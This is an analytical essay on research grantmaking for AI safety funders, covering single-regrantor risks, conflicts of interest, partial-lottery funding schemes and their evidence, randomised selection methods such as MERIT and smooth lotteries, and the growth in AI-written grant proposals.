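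When any one regrantor can fund a project alone, adding regrantors makes both harmful projects and good but unusual ones more likely to be funded. Suppose 50 regrantors independently judge a project that would do more harm than good, and each has a 5% chance of mistaking it for a good one. The chance that at least one of them funds it is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. An excellent but strange project that each regrantor has only a 5% chance of appreciating is just as likely to be funded.

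Whether this is a good trade depends on what the bad projects do. If they only waste their grants, a funder can put up with many of them for the sake of a few excellent ones. But if a project would help companies build more dangerous models, one person's mistake affects everybody, and it makes sense to let a second person block the grant. The second person needn't like the project, only agree that it isn't harmful. Lightcone Commons gives its funders and evaluators no way to block one another's grants.

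In practice, regrantors don't judge independently. Joel Becker was the only Manifund regrantor to back Lyptus Research, an early-stage AI safety group in Sydney, and gave it $150,000. Becker wrote publicly that colleagues, one in particular, had influenced this view extremely heavily. Consulting them was sensible and probably caught mistakes that someone working alone would have missed. But it also means that a donor who spreads money over ten regrantors may get far fewer than ten independent opinions.

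The applications that reach a person deciding alone may also be worse than they look. Founders keep applying after other funders turn them down, and some of those funders may have had good reasons that they never published. A grantmaker at a large foundation can ask the colleague who handled last year's application, but a part-time regrantor might not know that the founder had applied elsewhere. *SFF is very suboptimal* lists this kind of adverse selection among the problems that SFF may not be equipped to handle, and says SFF's recommenders lack information that professional grantmakers have. Calling one of the larger funders would often supply the missing information, if that funder is willing to talk.

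Conflicts of interest are harder to avoid, because the people who know a small field best also know the applicants. Mowshowitz evaluates grants for both SFF and Lightcone Commons, and helps raise money for Balsa Research, a nonprofit seeking $650,000. *Giving Tuesday* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes both Balsa's appeal and his own funding advice, so readers could see both roles. This conflict is mild because Balsa's appeal is about reforming a US shipping law. An evaluator who advises an alignment organisation, or lives with someone who works there, would face a much more awkward conflict when a competing organisation applied.

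A committee member with a conflict of interest can leave the room while the others decide. When one person makes the whole decision, the usual safeguard is to refuse the grant, so applicants can lose out because the funder knows them too well. Alexander gave complicated conflicts of interest as another reason for turning down Astral Codex Ten applicants. A regranting programme can avoid this by giving budgets to at least two people in each research area who don't work together, and letting either pass an application to the other.

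## What happened when funders drew lots?

Choosing winners at random avoids at least one problem with letting one person decide, which is that they might favour a friend. Since 2013, several science funders have tried partial lotteries, which screen proposals by review and then pick some or all of the winners at random. Most did so mainly for reasons other than speed. *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?* (Stafford, Rombach and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which funders' strongest motive was fairness once reviewers could no longer separate the proposals.

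### From application to draw

The Health Research Council of New Zealand was the first to draw lots. Its Explorer Grants pay up to NZ$150,000 over two years for unusual, early-stage health research, and account for about 2% of its spending. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020) explains that the council considered a draw fair and transparent, and doubted that anyone could sensibly score such risky ideas against each other.

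The Health Research Council of New Zealand's *2026 Explorer Grant Application Guidelines* (2025) describe how the council's grant lottery works. Applicants describe the project in six pages without naming themselves. Staff check the format and confirm that a host organisation supports the application. Three committee members then read the proposal separately and vote on whether the idea could transform its field, is workable and is likely to improve Māori health. If a majority agree that it meets all three criteria, it goes into the draw. Staff put these proposals in random order and offer grants in that order until the money runs out, subject to the council's final approval.

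Reviewers still do most of the selecting. They accounted for 91% of the rejections between 2013 and 2019. In 2016 and 2018, the council could afford to fund every proposal that passed review, so the draw had no effect on which ones were funded.

The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, leaves much more to chance. Since 2022 its assessors have decided only whether an application for a Small Research Grant, worth up to £10,000, is good enough, and a draw among those that pass decides which are funded. The Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) says it wanted a simple, transparent process with less work for assessors and less room for unconscious bias. About 60% of applications pass, although the Academy's chief executive, Hetan Shah, put it at about half in Times Higher Education's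 *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025).

The Volkswagen Foundation added a lottery to jury selection in its Experiment! programme, which offered up to €120,000 for risky ideas in science and engineering. According to Knoke, in *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum*, staff cut each round to a shortlist of 80 to 120 applications, and a jury chose the best 15 to 20. From 2017 the foundation also put every eligible proposal on the shortlist into a drum, including the jury's choices, and drew the same number again. It hoped to support more women and early-career researchers, and to bypass juries in which junior members follow senior ones. More than 5,000 people applied over the programme's eight rounds, so on average fewer than one application in five can have reached the drum.

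The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) draws lots only to break ties. Its president, Matthias Egger, says bias often affects the final choice between similar applications (*Swiss funder draws lots to make grant decisions*, 2021). After a trial in one fellowship scheme, the foundation extended the draw to all its schemes (Research Professional News, *‘Unbiased’ approach will be used if peer review and debates cannot separate proposals*). It expected to draw lots rarely, and told applicants that a "small share" of applications might be affected (SNSF, 2019). The draw was still in use in 2026, when new limits on applications made an exception for proposals affected by random selection (fundsforNGOs, 2026).

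In 2023 the University of Leeds tried drawing lots only for mid-ranked proposals, in an internal scheme for improving research culture. Pairs of reviewers answered six yes-or-no questions about each proposal, as Davies and Ingram describe in *Sceptics and champions*. Six new proposals got six yeses and were funded outright. Another six got five yeses and entered the draw, and the first one drawn used up the remaining money. Leeds had also planned to draw again if the result favoured a privileged group. That plan was well meant, but redrawing until the funder likes the result brings back the discretion that the draw was meant to remove.

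Germany's Foundation for Innovation in Higher Education, which funds teaching projects, draws lots before any review instead of after it. Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025) studied its 2024 round in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*. Applicants described their idea in 1,500 characters, and the foundation drew 500 applicants, who were the only ones allowed to submit a full proposal. Reviewers then picked 152 winners. Villum Fonden, the Danish foundation with the golden tickets, has used a similar draw in its last two rounds because success rates were falling, according to the Research on Research Institute's *‘Lottery First’ methods*.

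| Scheme | Entered the draw | Won the draw |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, 2013–19 | 86 of 394 (22%) | 56 (65%) |
| British Academy, 2024–25 | About 670 of 1,116 (60%) | 231 (34%) |
| University of Leeds, 2023 | 6 of 32 (19%) | 1 (17%) |
| German teaching grants, 2024 | 5,792 of 6,033 (96%) | 500 (9%), who then faced review |

The British Academy figure for entrants is based on the assumption that 60% of applicants passed assessment in that round too. If so, the draw turned away about as many people as the assessors did.

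### Does a draw save time?

Someone has to read the applications before lots are drawn, although the draw itself takes seconds. New Zealand's 2026 round closed on 30 January, with a decision due nearly four months later, in late May. That is about twice as long as the Astralis call allows, even though the council had just dropped its committee meeting.

Applicants don't save much time either. Of the 126 New Zealand applicants who answered a survey by Liu and colleagues, 75% said the lottery didn't change how long they spent on the application, and only 16% said they spent less. The median time spent was ten days. This is unsurprising, since applicants have to convince a panel before their proposals can enter the draw.

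At Leeds, four of the seven reviewers who gave feedback had spent as long as they would have under the old system, and the other three couldn't compare. The organisers had an easier time because they needed 14 reviewers instead of 20 and got every review back, whereas 15 reviews were missing the year before. But Leeds had also cut the number of reviewers per proposal from three to two and made them work in pairs, which probably explains much of the improvement.

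The British Academy's applicant pool has grown by about 70%, so its assessors' total workload has gone up unless they now spend at least 41% less time on each application. The director of the Leverhulme Trust, which helps pay for the grants, says the trial has reduced the burden on reviewers but doesn't say by how many hours.

A draw can more plausibly replace the final selection meeting. In 2020, Covid-19 prevented the selection committee of Germany's Alexander von Humboldt Foundation from meeting in full, and the foundation awarded 10% of that year's fellowships by lottery. Of these cases, this one comes closest to a funder drawing lots because it was short of time, though Research Professional News' *Alexander von Humboldt Foundation adopted randomised process for whittling down applications* (2020) gives few details of how the draw worked.

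Drawing lots before review seems to save much more. Luebber and colleagues estimate that the German teaching scheme took €4.19 million worth of working time from applicants, reviewers and staff in 2024, 68% less than the €13.13 million it would have taken if everyone interested had submitted a full proposal. But most of the saving comes from asking most people for only a short form, which a funder could do without a lottery.

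In the survey, applicants and their collaborators reported spending an average of 10.7 hours on the short form and 72 hours on the full proposal, or roughly 98,000 hours altogether. Having two people each spend ten minutes reading every eligible short form would have added about 1,900 hours, or 2%. That would be worth doing if ten minutes is enough to spot the hopeless ideas. Short forms can still take up much of applicants' time. About two thirds of the applicants' hours went into these 1,500-character forms.

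### Who applies, and who wins?

The British Academy's lottery seems to have changed who applies more than how fairly the Academy chooses among applicants. Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change...*, compared its small grants with two of its fellowship schemes before and after the lottery began. They found that about 500 more people a year applied, with an especially large rise among Asian and British Asian researchers. The comparison with the fellowships makes it less likely that applications rose because academics were applying for everything more often.

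Before the lottery, Asian and Asian British researchers submitted 13% of applications and won 11% of awards. Under it, they submit 19% and win 17%. The gap is still two percentage points, so the extra awards came from the extra applications. Shah's figures for all non-white researchers, which cover the first four rounds, show a bigger change. Their share of applications rose from 25% to 35%, while their share of awards rose from 19% to 34%, nearly closing the gap. Selection may therefore have become fairer for some groups. A draw gives everyone in it the same chance, so any remaining gap must come from the assessors' threshold or from luck.

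The change had little effect on how awards were spread across institutions. Researchers outside Oxford, Cambridge and London, together with independent scholars, won 85% of awards before it and 87% after.

More applicants also means more rejections. In the 2025–26 round, the British Academy received over 1,200 applications and made 244 awards, a success rate of 19%. It has since changed its rules so that an unsuccessful proposal must skip a round before it can be resubmitted (*BA/Leverhulme Small Research Grant Scheme Guidance 2026-2027*). Such a rule makes sense for a lottery because applicants would otherwise have good reason to keep resubmitting the same proposal. A proposal that passes the threshold and has a one-in-three chance each time would have a 70% chance of winning at least once in three consecutive rounds.

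The other evidence on who wins is harder to interpret. At the Volkswagen Foundation, women led one in six funded projects before the lottery and one in four afterwards, but more women were also applying by the last rounds. In the German teaching scheme, women made up 38.0% of winners in 2022, when the foundation took the first 600 proposals to arrive and then closed the portal, and 47.4% in 2024, when it used a lottery instead. The 2022 rule may well have favoured people with fewer other duties, so the increase doesn't show how a lottery compares with ordinary review.

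Davies and Ingram report that the Technopolis review for UK Research and Innovation found that, after introducing a lottery, at least two funders had a more diverse group of winners and three others received more applications.

### Do applicants accept it?

In New Zealand, 63% of the applicants who answered the survey thought a lottery was acceptable for Explorer Grants, and 25% didn't. Only 40% wanted it for other kinds of grant. The 63% is probably higher than the share among all applicants, because winners were much more likely to answer and also liked the lottery more.

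| Applicants, 2013–18 | Answered the survey | Accepted the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Won the draw | 23 of 38 | 78% |
| Lost the draw | 5 of 14 | 60% |
| Rejected by the panel | 48 of 199 | 44% |

About 50% of all the 2013–18 applicants accepted the lottery, assuming those who didn't answer felt the same as those with the same result who did. Among the 2019 applicants, who didn't yet know their results, 74% accepted it. The group least happy with the lottery had never reached the draw, so some of their dislike may have been disappointment with the panel.

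Applicants to the German teaching scheme preferred the draw by 49.6% to 47.8%, mainly because it saved them work. But most thought ordinary review was fairer and would fund better projects. At Leeds, four of the 12 applicants who gave feedback weren't convinced at all by the case for a lottery, and two of those four had won.

Many applicants object that a draw wastes the care they put into a proposal, and some call it gambling with people's careers. *A Partial History of Partial Randomisation* (Stafford, 2024) quotes the economist Pierre Azoulay's reply that the existing system already gambles with careers, "just in a haphazard way". This is hard to dispute for proposals near the funding line, because a second panel would often choose differently. The reply is much weaker for applicants whose proposals nearly every reviewer would have ranked near the top.

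That applicant has a real grievance if the funder draws lots among all proposals above a threshold. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out that a clearly stronger proposal can then lose to a clearly weaker one. One Leeds reviewer thought this had happened there, with the proposals they considered best losing to others that were only good enough. Ten of the New Zealand respondents independently suggested funding the outstanding proposals directly and drawing lots among the rest. Leeds and the Volkswagen Foundation both did a version of this.

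Losing a draw may be easier to bear than being rejected by a committee. Shah says that British Academy applicants who lose the draw can tell their departments they passed the quality test and were unlucky. But they don't learn what to improve for next time. Some Leeds applicants couldn't tell from their rejection email whether they had failed the review or lost the draw. A funder could fix this by adding one sentence to the email.

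Casadevall and Fang (2016), in *Reply to "Funding by Lottery"*, argue that government agencies resist lotteries because they don't want to admit that reviewers can't reliably rank applications. A private AI safety donor has less to fear from that admission, but prestige could be a bigger problem. Dagmar Simon, who helped to evaluate the Volkswagen scheme, says universities treated its lottery winners like any other grantees largely because the foundation is so well regarded. Universities might not do the same for grantees of a little-known new fund, who may need its endorsement to raise money elsewhere.

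### Is the research any worse?

At a conference in 2022, critics of the Volkswagen scheme argued that funding must depend on scientific quality and that a draw risks making the choice arbitrary. Ulrike Bischler, who ran the programme, replied that 60% of the jury's choices and 60% of the drawn projects had led to publications, and that the two groups didn't differ in their numbers of articles or patent applications.

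This is encouraging, but the comparison is too small to be conclusive. The programme funded 183 projects, some before the lottery began, so neither group can have had many more than 90. Even with 90 in each, the true publication rates could easily differ by 14 percentage points. Publication rates also don't show whether any project made an important discovery, which was the programme's purpose in funding risky ideas.

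The British Academy has no comparable results yet. Its grants last up to two years, so a three-year trial was too short to see what came of them, and the Academy has extended the trial to 2028.

A proper test would assign proposals at random to be decided either by a lottery or by a panel, and then compare the funded projects. Stafford and colleagues worked out what this would take at a large British health research programme. They wanted a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations in how much patients benefited, using the usual 5% significance level. The standard formula gives

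projects per group = 2 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / 0.4² ≈ 132,

where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 1.28 from the 90% chance of detection. That makes 264 funded projects. If one application in five wins, the trial needs 1,320 applications. With 180 suitable applications a year, it would take 7.3 years just to award the grants, and about another ten to see whether patients benefited.

The numbers get so large because only funded projects have results. In another example from Stafford and colleagues, a call with 100 applications provides 300 investigators to survey and 400 reviews to compare, but only ten grants. Halving the difference to be detected also quadruples the number of projects needed. To detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations instead of 0.4, the trial would need about 1,050 funded projects and 29 years of applications.

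The true difference is probably smaller than 0.4 standard deviations. By the earlier rough estimate, having three reviewers pick the best tenth of all proposals raises later success by only 0.34 standard deviations over choosing at random. Ranking should help even less among proposals that have already passed a screening. A trial with 264 projects would then most likely find no clear difference, which supporters of lotteries might wrongly take as proof that panels add nothing.

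Funders can answer some questions about lotteries without running a trial. Stafford and colleagues suggest "shadow experiments", in which a funder makes its decisions as usual and calculates what a draw from the same applications would have produced. If a panel funds ten of 100 acceptable proposals, the funder can work out exactly how often a draw would have produced a given mix of people or subjects. It can't find out how the projects that nobody funded would have turned out.

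### Using the draw to measure what a grant does

Researchers can also use a lottery to measure how much difference the money makes, by comparing applicants who won the draw with those who lost. Both groups passed the same review and only chance separated them, so a difference in their later work should come from the grant. This comparison does not test whether a lottery picks better projects than a panel would.

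New Zealand's draw made possible the first such experiment in medical research funding. The study, involving Oxford's Health Economics Research Centre, followed 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 0.95 times as many papers as losers (interval 0.67 to 1.39), and their work drew 1.06 times as many citations (interval 0.79 to 1.43). A sample of 88 people is too small to tell whether the grant made no difference or raised output by a third. Casadevall and Fang had strongly suspected that going without funding would hurt productivity, but some of the losers may have found money elsewhere.

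The British Academy's lottery should give a clearer answer, because each round now has roughly 230 winners and over 400 applicants who passed the review but lost the draw. Philip Clarke, who worked on the New Zealand study, is helping to analyse the results.

We found no AI safety funder that chooses between applications by drawing lots, and *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* names none among the funders that do. A small private fund could have done so without announcing it. The nearest known case is the Future Fund, which partly randomised who got a regranting budget but let those people choose the projects.

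A lottery might suit some of these funders simply as a way to learn what their grants achieve. If the Long-Term Future Fund had drawn lots in 2023 to decide which of its on-hold grants to fund first, it would have had a fair comparison group at almost no cost.

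## When is drawing lots better than choosing the highest score?

A funder can learn from a lottery even if the draw picks no better than a panel would. Probability theory gives a reason to doubt some supporters' stronger claim that, because reviewers can't reliably rank good proposals, drawing lots should fund projects at least as good as those a panel would choose.

Goldberg, Fanti and Shah prove in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* that a funder never gains expected value by randomising if it knows the probability of every combination of true quality and review scores. Once the reviews are in, each possible list of winners has an expected value, and a draw between lists is worth the average of their values, weighted by each list's chance of being drawn. That average can't exceed the highest value among them, so the funder does at least as well by choosing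 the list with the highest expected value.

Suppose that, given everything in the reviews, one proposal has an expected value of 5.1 and another 4.9. Tossing a coin between them has an expected value of 5.0, so choosing the first is better by 0.1. Noisier reviews bring the two estimates closer together and shrink this advantage, but it disappears only if they tie exactly. Even weak scores can beat chance, as the panel mean did in Wang's comparison with a lottery.

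The proof assumes that the funder's model is correct, but Goldberg, Fanti and Shah doubt that real funders have a correct model. Models of reviewer strictness have performed poorly in practice, and funders rarely find out a proposal's true quality, so they can't check whether their model is right. The proof also leaves out any benefits of the draw itself, such as fairness or saved time.

The loss from drawing lots depends on how far down the ranking the draw reaches. The figures below extend the earlier rough estimate for three reviewers per proposal to a funder that still funds one proposal in ten but draws the winners from a larger group.

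| How the funder chooses | Winners' later success (standard deviations above the pool) |
|---|---|
| Highest scores | 0.34 |
| Draw among the top 20% | 0.27 |
| Draw among the top 45% | 0.17 |
| Draw among the top 60% | 0.13 |
| Draw among all proposals | 0 |

A funder that draws lots among twice as many proposals as its budget covers loses about a fifth of the benefit of review. Drawing from the top 60%, roughly the share that passes at the British Academy, loses more than half. The actual loss also depends on which proposals are in the draw. NIH scores were most informative in the top few percent, so a funder can reduce the loss by funding those proposals directly.

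### Who should enter the draw?

Under the Swiss National Science Foundation's rule, few proposals enter the draw. In *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021) model each score as the sum of the overall average, the proposal's quality, the reviewer's strictness and some noise. They use this model to estimate each proposal's expected rank, which is one plus the sum of each rival's probability of being better. The funding line is the expected rank of the last proposal the budget covers.

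Each proposal also gets an interval that, according to the model, has a 50% chance of containing its true rank. The foundation funds proposals whose intervals lie wholly on the better side of the funding line and rejects those wholly on the worse side. It then draws lots among the proposals whose intervals cross the line to allocate the remaining money.

Heyard and colleagues call the 50% a "political choice" rather than a statistical requirement. It keeps the draw small, which matters because lotteries are controversial. They applied the rule to 79 fellowship applications that five panels had discussed in February 2020. Three panels needed no draw, and in each of the other two, four applications would have competed for two places.

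Most funders that draw lots use a simpler rule, which gives every proposal above a threshold the same chance. Six invented proposals competing for three grants show the difference. The intervals are for quality scores, so higher is better.

| Proposal | Estimate | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 4.6–5.4 |
| B | 4.5 | 4.3–4.7 |
| C | 4.2 | 3.8–4.6 |
| D | 4.1 | 3.7–4.5 |
| E | 3.9 | 3.5–4.3 |
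| F | 3.0 | 2.6–3.4 |

C has the third-highest estimate, so the funding line is 4.2. Under the Swiss rule, A and B get grants, F gets nothing, and C, D and E each have a one-in-three chance of the last grant.

If the panel decides only that F isn't good enough and draws three winners from the other five, each has a 60% chance of a grant. There is a 30% chance that E wins and A loses, although A's whole interval lies above E's. A loses 40% of the time, and when it does, at least one of D and E gets a grant.

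The Swiss rule avoids this, but the proof applies directly to the rule because the rule relies on a full probability model. If the model is right, choosing C is at least as good as drawing among C, D and E, though the difference is probably small. In simulations based on the Swiss process, drawing by this rule found about as many of the best proposals as choosing by the model's estimates. Choosing by raw average scores did much worse, because raw averages don't correct for strict reviewers. But the simulations assumed that strictness varied twice as much as random error, and strictness mattered little at the Norwegian funders.

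### Planning for the worst case

A funder that doesn't trust its probability model can use MERIT, a method from the same paper based only on the order of the intervals. If one proposal's interval lies wholly above another's, MERIT treats it as better. If the intervals overlap, either proposal could be better, so many rankings are usually possible. For any set of winning chances, the worst case is the possible ranking under which the funder would pick the fewest of the truly best proposals on average. MERIT sets the chances to make that average as high as possible.

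Of the six proposals, A has an interval above those of D, E and F, so A must be in the top three and gets a grant. F's interval lies below all the others, so F gets none. That leaves B, C, D and E for the other two grants. Their intervals all overlap (B's and E's only touch, at 4.3, which MERIT counts as an overlap), so any two of them could be the best two. If the funder gave one pair lower chances, the worst case would be that this pair was the best, so each of the four gets a 50% chance.

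| Rule | Chances of A, B, C, D, E (%) | Winners' average estimate | Top three funded, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest estimates | 100, 100, 100, 0, 0 | 4.57 | 1.00 |
| Swiss rule | 100, 100, 33, 33, 33 | 4.52 | 1.67 |
| Draw among all but F | 60, 60, 60, 60, 60 | 4.34 | 1.80 |
| MERIT | 100, 50, 50, 50, 50 | 4.45 | 2.00 |

Choosing the highest estimates is best if the estimates are right. In the worst case, however, it funds only one of the true top three, while MERIT funds two on average. But MERIT gives B and E the same chance of funding, although B's estimate is 0.6 points higher.

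This makes sense only for a funder that puts no trust in its estimates within the intervals. The calculation works like a game against an opponent who sees the funder's rule and then picks the most damaging ranking. Randomising helps because the opponent can't target a fixed list. But no opponent chooses how real proposals rank, so a grantmaker who thinks B is probably better than E should give B a higher chance of funding.

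On real Swiss reviews of 353 proposals, MERIT and the Swiss rule hardly differed, and both put fewer than 4% of the proposals in the draw. Under both methods, adding a grant can lower a proposal's chance of funding, which would be hard to explain to an applicant. When the number of grants rose from 89 to 90 under the Swiss rule, some proposals' chances fell from 75% to 52%, because moving the funding line changes which proposals are guaranteed a grant and which enter the draw.

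### One point on one review

A lottery should stop tiny score differences from deciding who wins, but in some lotteries those differences still decide which proposals enter the draw. In *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026) tried every possible one-point change to a single review. The table shows the largest resulting change in any proposal's chance of winning when one in ten proposals wins.

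| Review data | Swiss rule | MERIT |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Swiss grants | 0.92 | 0.47 |

These are worst cases, and most one-point changes may do much less. The Swiss foundation also funds about 30% of these proposals, not 10%, and at a 33% funding rate the largest shift under its rule was 0.52. Choosing the highest scores is even less stable, since one point can move a proposal from certain rejection to certain funding.

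Among the invented proposals, a jump happens if one of C's four reviews rises by a point. C's estimate and the line both move to 4.45, and C's interval moves up too. B's interval now crosses the line, so B loses its guaranteed grant, while E drops out of the draw. B, C and D then compete for two grants, each with a 67% chance. D's chance has doubled only because a rival got a better review.

Goldberg and colleagues propose a lottery in which the chance of winning rises steadily with the score:

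chance = w × average score − c, with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 as 1.

The funder chooses the slope w, then sets c so that the chances add up to the number of grants. If w is 1, c is 3.675. A is then certain to win, B has an 82.5% chance, C 52.5%, D 42.5%, E 22.5% and F zero. After the extra point, C's chance rises to about 71%, and B, D and E each lose about six percentage points.

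The winners' average estimate is 4.51, almost the same as under the Swiss rule. With k grants and n proposals, the winners' expected total score falls short of the highest possible total by at most k(1 − k/n) / (4w). Here that limit is 0.375 points, and the actual shortfall is 0.16. A steeper slope (larger w) lowers the limit but makes each proposal's chance of winning more sensitive to a single review.

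This method suits a small AI safety fund better than the Swiss rule or MERIT, because it needs only average scores and a spreadsheet. The Swiss fellowship panels had 14 to 29 members, whereas a fund with two reviewers per proposal can hardly estimate an interval. However, a clearly better proposal could still lose to a worse one under this method, and Goldberg and colleagues haven't studied how it affects reviewers' behaviour.

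### Would applicants spend less time?

When grants are scarce, applicants may waste much of the money's benefit by trying to outdo each other's proposals. *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2019) models this mathematically. In the model, each researcher has an idea of a certain value and decides how much work to put into the proposal. Better ideas are easier to write up well. Writing takes time from research, but the researcher recovers a third of that loss because writing sharpens the idea. In the extreme case of perfect reviewers and a single grant for a large field, the research lost to proposal writing is worth as much as the research funded.

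A draw reduces this waste by making it less valuable to pass review. Suppose 45% of proposals qualify for a draw and 15% of all proposals win. Qualifying is then worth a third of a grant, so researchers put in a third as much effort as they would if all 45% were funded. There are also a third as many grants, so the waste per grant is the same in both cases. In the model, efficiency depends only on the share of proposals that qualify, however few win.

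The draw also lowers the average value of the funded projects, so it is better only if the time saved is worth more than that loss. Gross and Bergstrom didn't take their parameters from data, and in 2019 they knew of no study comparing the efficiency of real lotteries and competitions.

The New Zealand scheme is a rough test of the model. About a third of those who reached that draw lost, so under the model, applicants should have put in about a third less effort than without a draw. But few of the applicants Liu and colleagues surveyed had spent less time. The model describes applicants who have learned from experience how much effort is worthwhile, so the habits of those surveyed may change later.

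The claim that competition drives applicants' effort more than the application form does has better support. In 2012, two biology divisions of the NSF replaced two one-stage competitions a year with a single two-stage one, partly to reduce applicants' work, but the total work hardly fell. German applicants surveyed by Luebber and colleagues also spent long hours on a very short form, which fits the same pattern.

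For AI safety funders, the time a lottery could save matters more when grants are small. In the earlier example of a two-stage call with 500 applicants, if ten won, applicants would together spend 150 hours per grant awarded, or about a month of one person's work. That is minor for a $500,000 grant but too much for a $10,000 one. Gross and Bergstrom also suggest letting programme officers look for promising researchers themselves, as Coefficient already does when it searches for founders.

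### Is it fairer?

Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, expect a lottery to reduce cronyism and bias against women, minorities and new investigators. But it can do this only among proposals that reach the draw, so it won't help newcomers whom reviewers unfairly reject before then.

Noisy review already involves a lot of luck, but the luck isn't spread evenly. An applicant whose research area has no supporter on the panel may lose this year and next, whereas a draw gives them a new chance each time.

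Equal chances may not be enough to make a loss fair. Spiekermann argues in *Good Reasons for Losers* that it must also be possible to truthfully tell losers that they could easily have won. A funder could say this to whichever of C, D and E lost in a Swiss draw. It could also say this to A if A lost the draw among all proposals except F, but A would still have a good complaint, because a clearly weaker proposal won.

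Fairness and effectiveness conflict least when proposals are nearly equal, because funding the weaker one then does little harm. A draw also helps when a grantmaker can't choose between a friend's project and a stranger's. If someone without a conflict of interest confirms that the two are about equally good, a draw gives both a fair chance.

### Does chance protect unusual ideas?

In *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration*, Avin used a computer simulation to argue that drawing lots can be better than choosing the highest score. Each point on a map is a possible research project, nearby points are similar projects, and a point's height is how much the result would matter. Simulated scientists finish a project, add its height to the field's total, move to the best neighbouring project, and compete with newcomers for the next grant. Discoveries lower the value of some remaining projects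 and can raise the value of others.

In the simulation, peer reviewers judge proposals by the results of similar past projects, so they favour places near known successes. A lottery also funds projects in unexplored places. On large maps, funding methods that included a lottery performed significantly better than peer review.

AI safety resembles a large map in some ways, because it is a young field with many possible directions and few researchers. But in Avin's model, all scientists are equally skilled and all their projects succeed, so the lottery never funds a team that can't do the work. Real grantmakers spend much of their time checking whether applicants can do it.

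The simulated reviewers also give no credit for exploring new directions. A real funder could give extra points to neglected directions and then choose the highest scores. The simulation is therefore good evidence against relying on reviewers who judge only by past results, but weaker evidence that a lottery is better than improved reviewing. Exploration also takes time to become useful. If transformative AI is two years away, a funder may have time for only one or two more rounds that build on the findings.

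Screening before the draw can also exclude unusual ideas that reviewers dislike. *Peer Review, Innovation, and Predicting the Future of Science* argues that supporters of lotteries trust peer review too much and so restrict lotteries too narrowly. Dropping screening would be reckless in AI safety, where some projects could do harm. A funder could instead ask reviewers only whether the team is competent and the project safe, then draw lots among ideas whose promise the reviewers can't judge.

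### Ending the discussion sooner

Panels can spend a long time on proposals near the funding line. The UK Metascience Unit, a government body that Goldberg and colleagues quote, says a draw lets panellists "agree to disagree" about similar scores. Heyard and colleagues expect their rule to avoid long discussions and the bias that can arise in them, but they don't measure how much time it saves.

Funding the proposals with the highest average scores, without discussion, takes no longer than drawing lots. The advantage of a lottery is mainly social, because panellists may accept a draw more easily than a decision based on a difference of 0.02 points, which they would feel they had to defend. A lottery might therefore help a fund whose managers argue over borderline cases, but it would save almost no time at Coefficient, where a typical grant doesn't go to a panel.

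### A draw large enough to learn from

When a rule sends few applications to a draw, it also leaves few winners and losers to compare. In the February 2020 example, the Swiss rule put eight fellowship applications into draws. At that rate, a funder would need more than 40 rounds to reach roughly 170 people per group, the number needed for the earlier comparison of funded and rejected applicants.

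A lottery with unequal chances can also provide a fair comparison if the evaluator weights applicants correctly. Each winner counts 1 / p times and each loser 1 / (1 − p) times, where p is that applicant's chance of winning. If E had a 22.5% chance and won, E counts about 4.4 times. Large weights make the result less precise, so the evaluator needs more applicants. Applicants who were certain to win or lose can't be part of the comparison.

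Drawing lots among applicants with a wide range of scores also lets a funder test its reviewers. Because chance decides which applicants get the money, the funder can check whether winners with higher scores did better. If the true correlation between scores and success were 0.2, the funder would need about 190 funded projects for an 80% chance of detecting it. At its 2022–23 pace, the Long-Term Future Fund would make that many grants in about ten months.

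## Can AI systems make quick review more reliable?

A funder could also test AI reviewers in this way. An AI system can read a proposal, check its budget and compare it with fifty others in minutes, so a fund with two grantmakers could have every application read a dozen times. But applicants can now use the same systems to write a competent proposal almost as fast.

### More applications, smoother prose

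The Research on Research Institute's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* reports that applications to 12 funders in six countries rose by 17% between 2022 and 2024 and by 57% between 2022 and 2025. This implies a rise of about a third in 2025 alone. Early data for 2026 suggest even faster growth, according to Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded*.

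AI probably explains only part of this. Growth ranged from 14% for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships, even though applicants to both can use the same chatbots. Science|Business' *Surge in proposals coincides with rising use of generative AI tools* also mentions other causes for the increase in applications to Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, where success rates in some calls fell as low as 2%.

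Writing a proposal takes less effort than it used to. In Future Campus' *Research Grant System Teeters on the Cusp of an AI Hellscape* (2026), a researcher describes giving an AI system the title and aim of a failed application. The draft took about twenty more prompts, and the researcher thought it could win funding with some polishing, though no panel judged it.

Good writing used to be some evidence that an applicant had thought hard about the work. For *IdeaTaste* (2026), six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals based on the literature up to 2025. Experts compared AI proposals with work that researchers published in 2026, without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the human work in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success, so a hurried reviewer who judges by the writing will overrate them.

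AI may also make proposals more alike. A study of 5,700 confidential proposals and 131,000 awards from the NSF and NIH linked AI use to less original ideas, according to Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026). Kellogg Insight's *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding* adds that the pattern held when comparing proposals by the same scientist. It therefore can't be explained by less original scientists using AI more, but scientists may still save their own effort for their best ideas and use AI for the rest.

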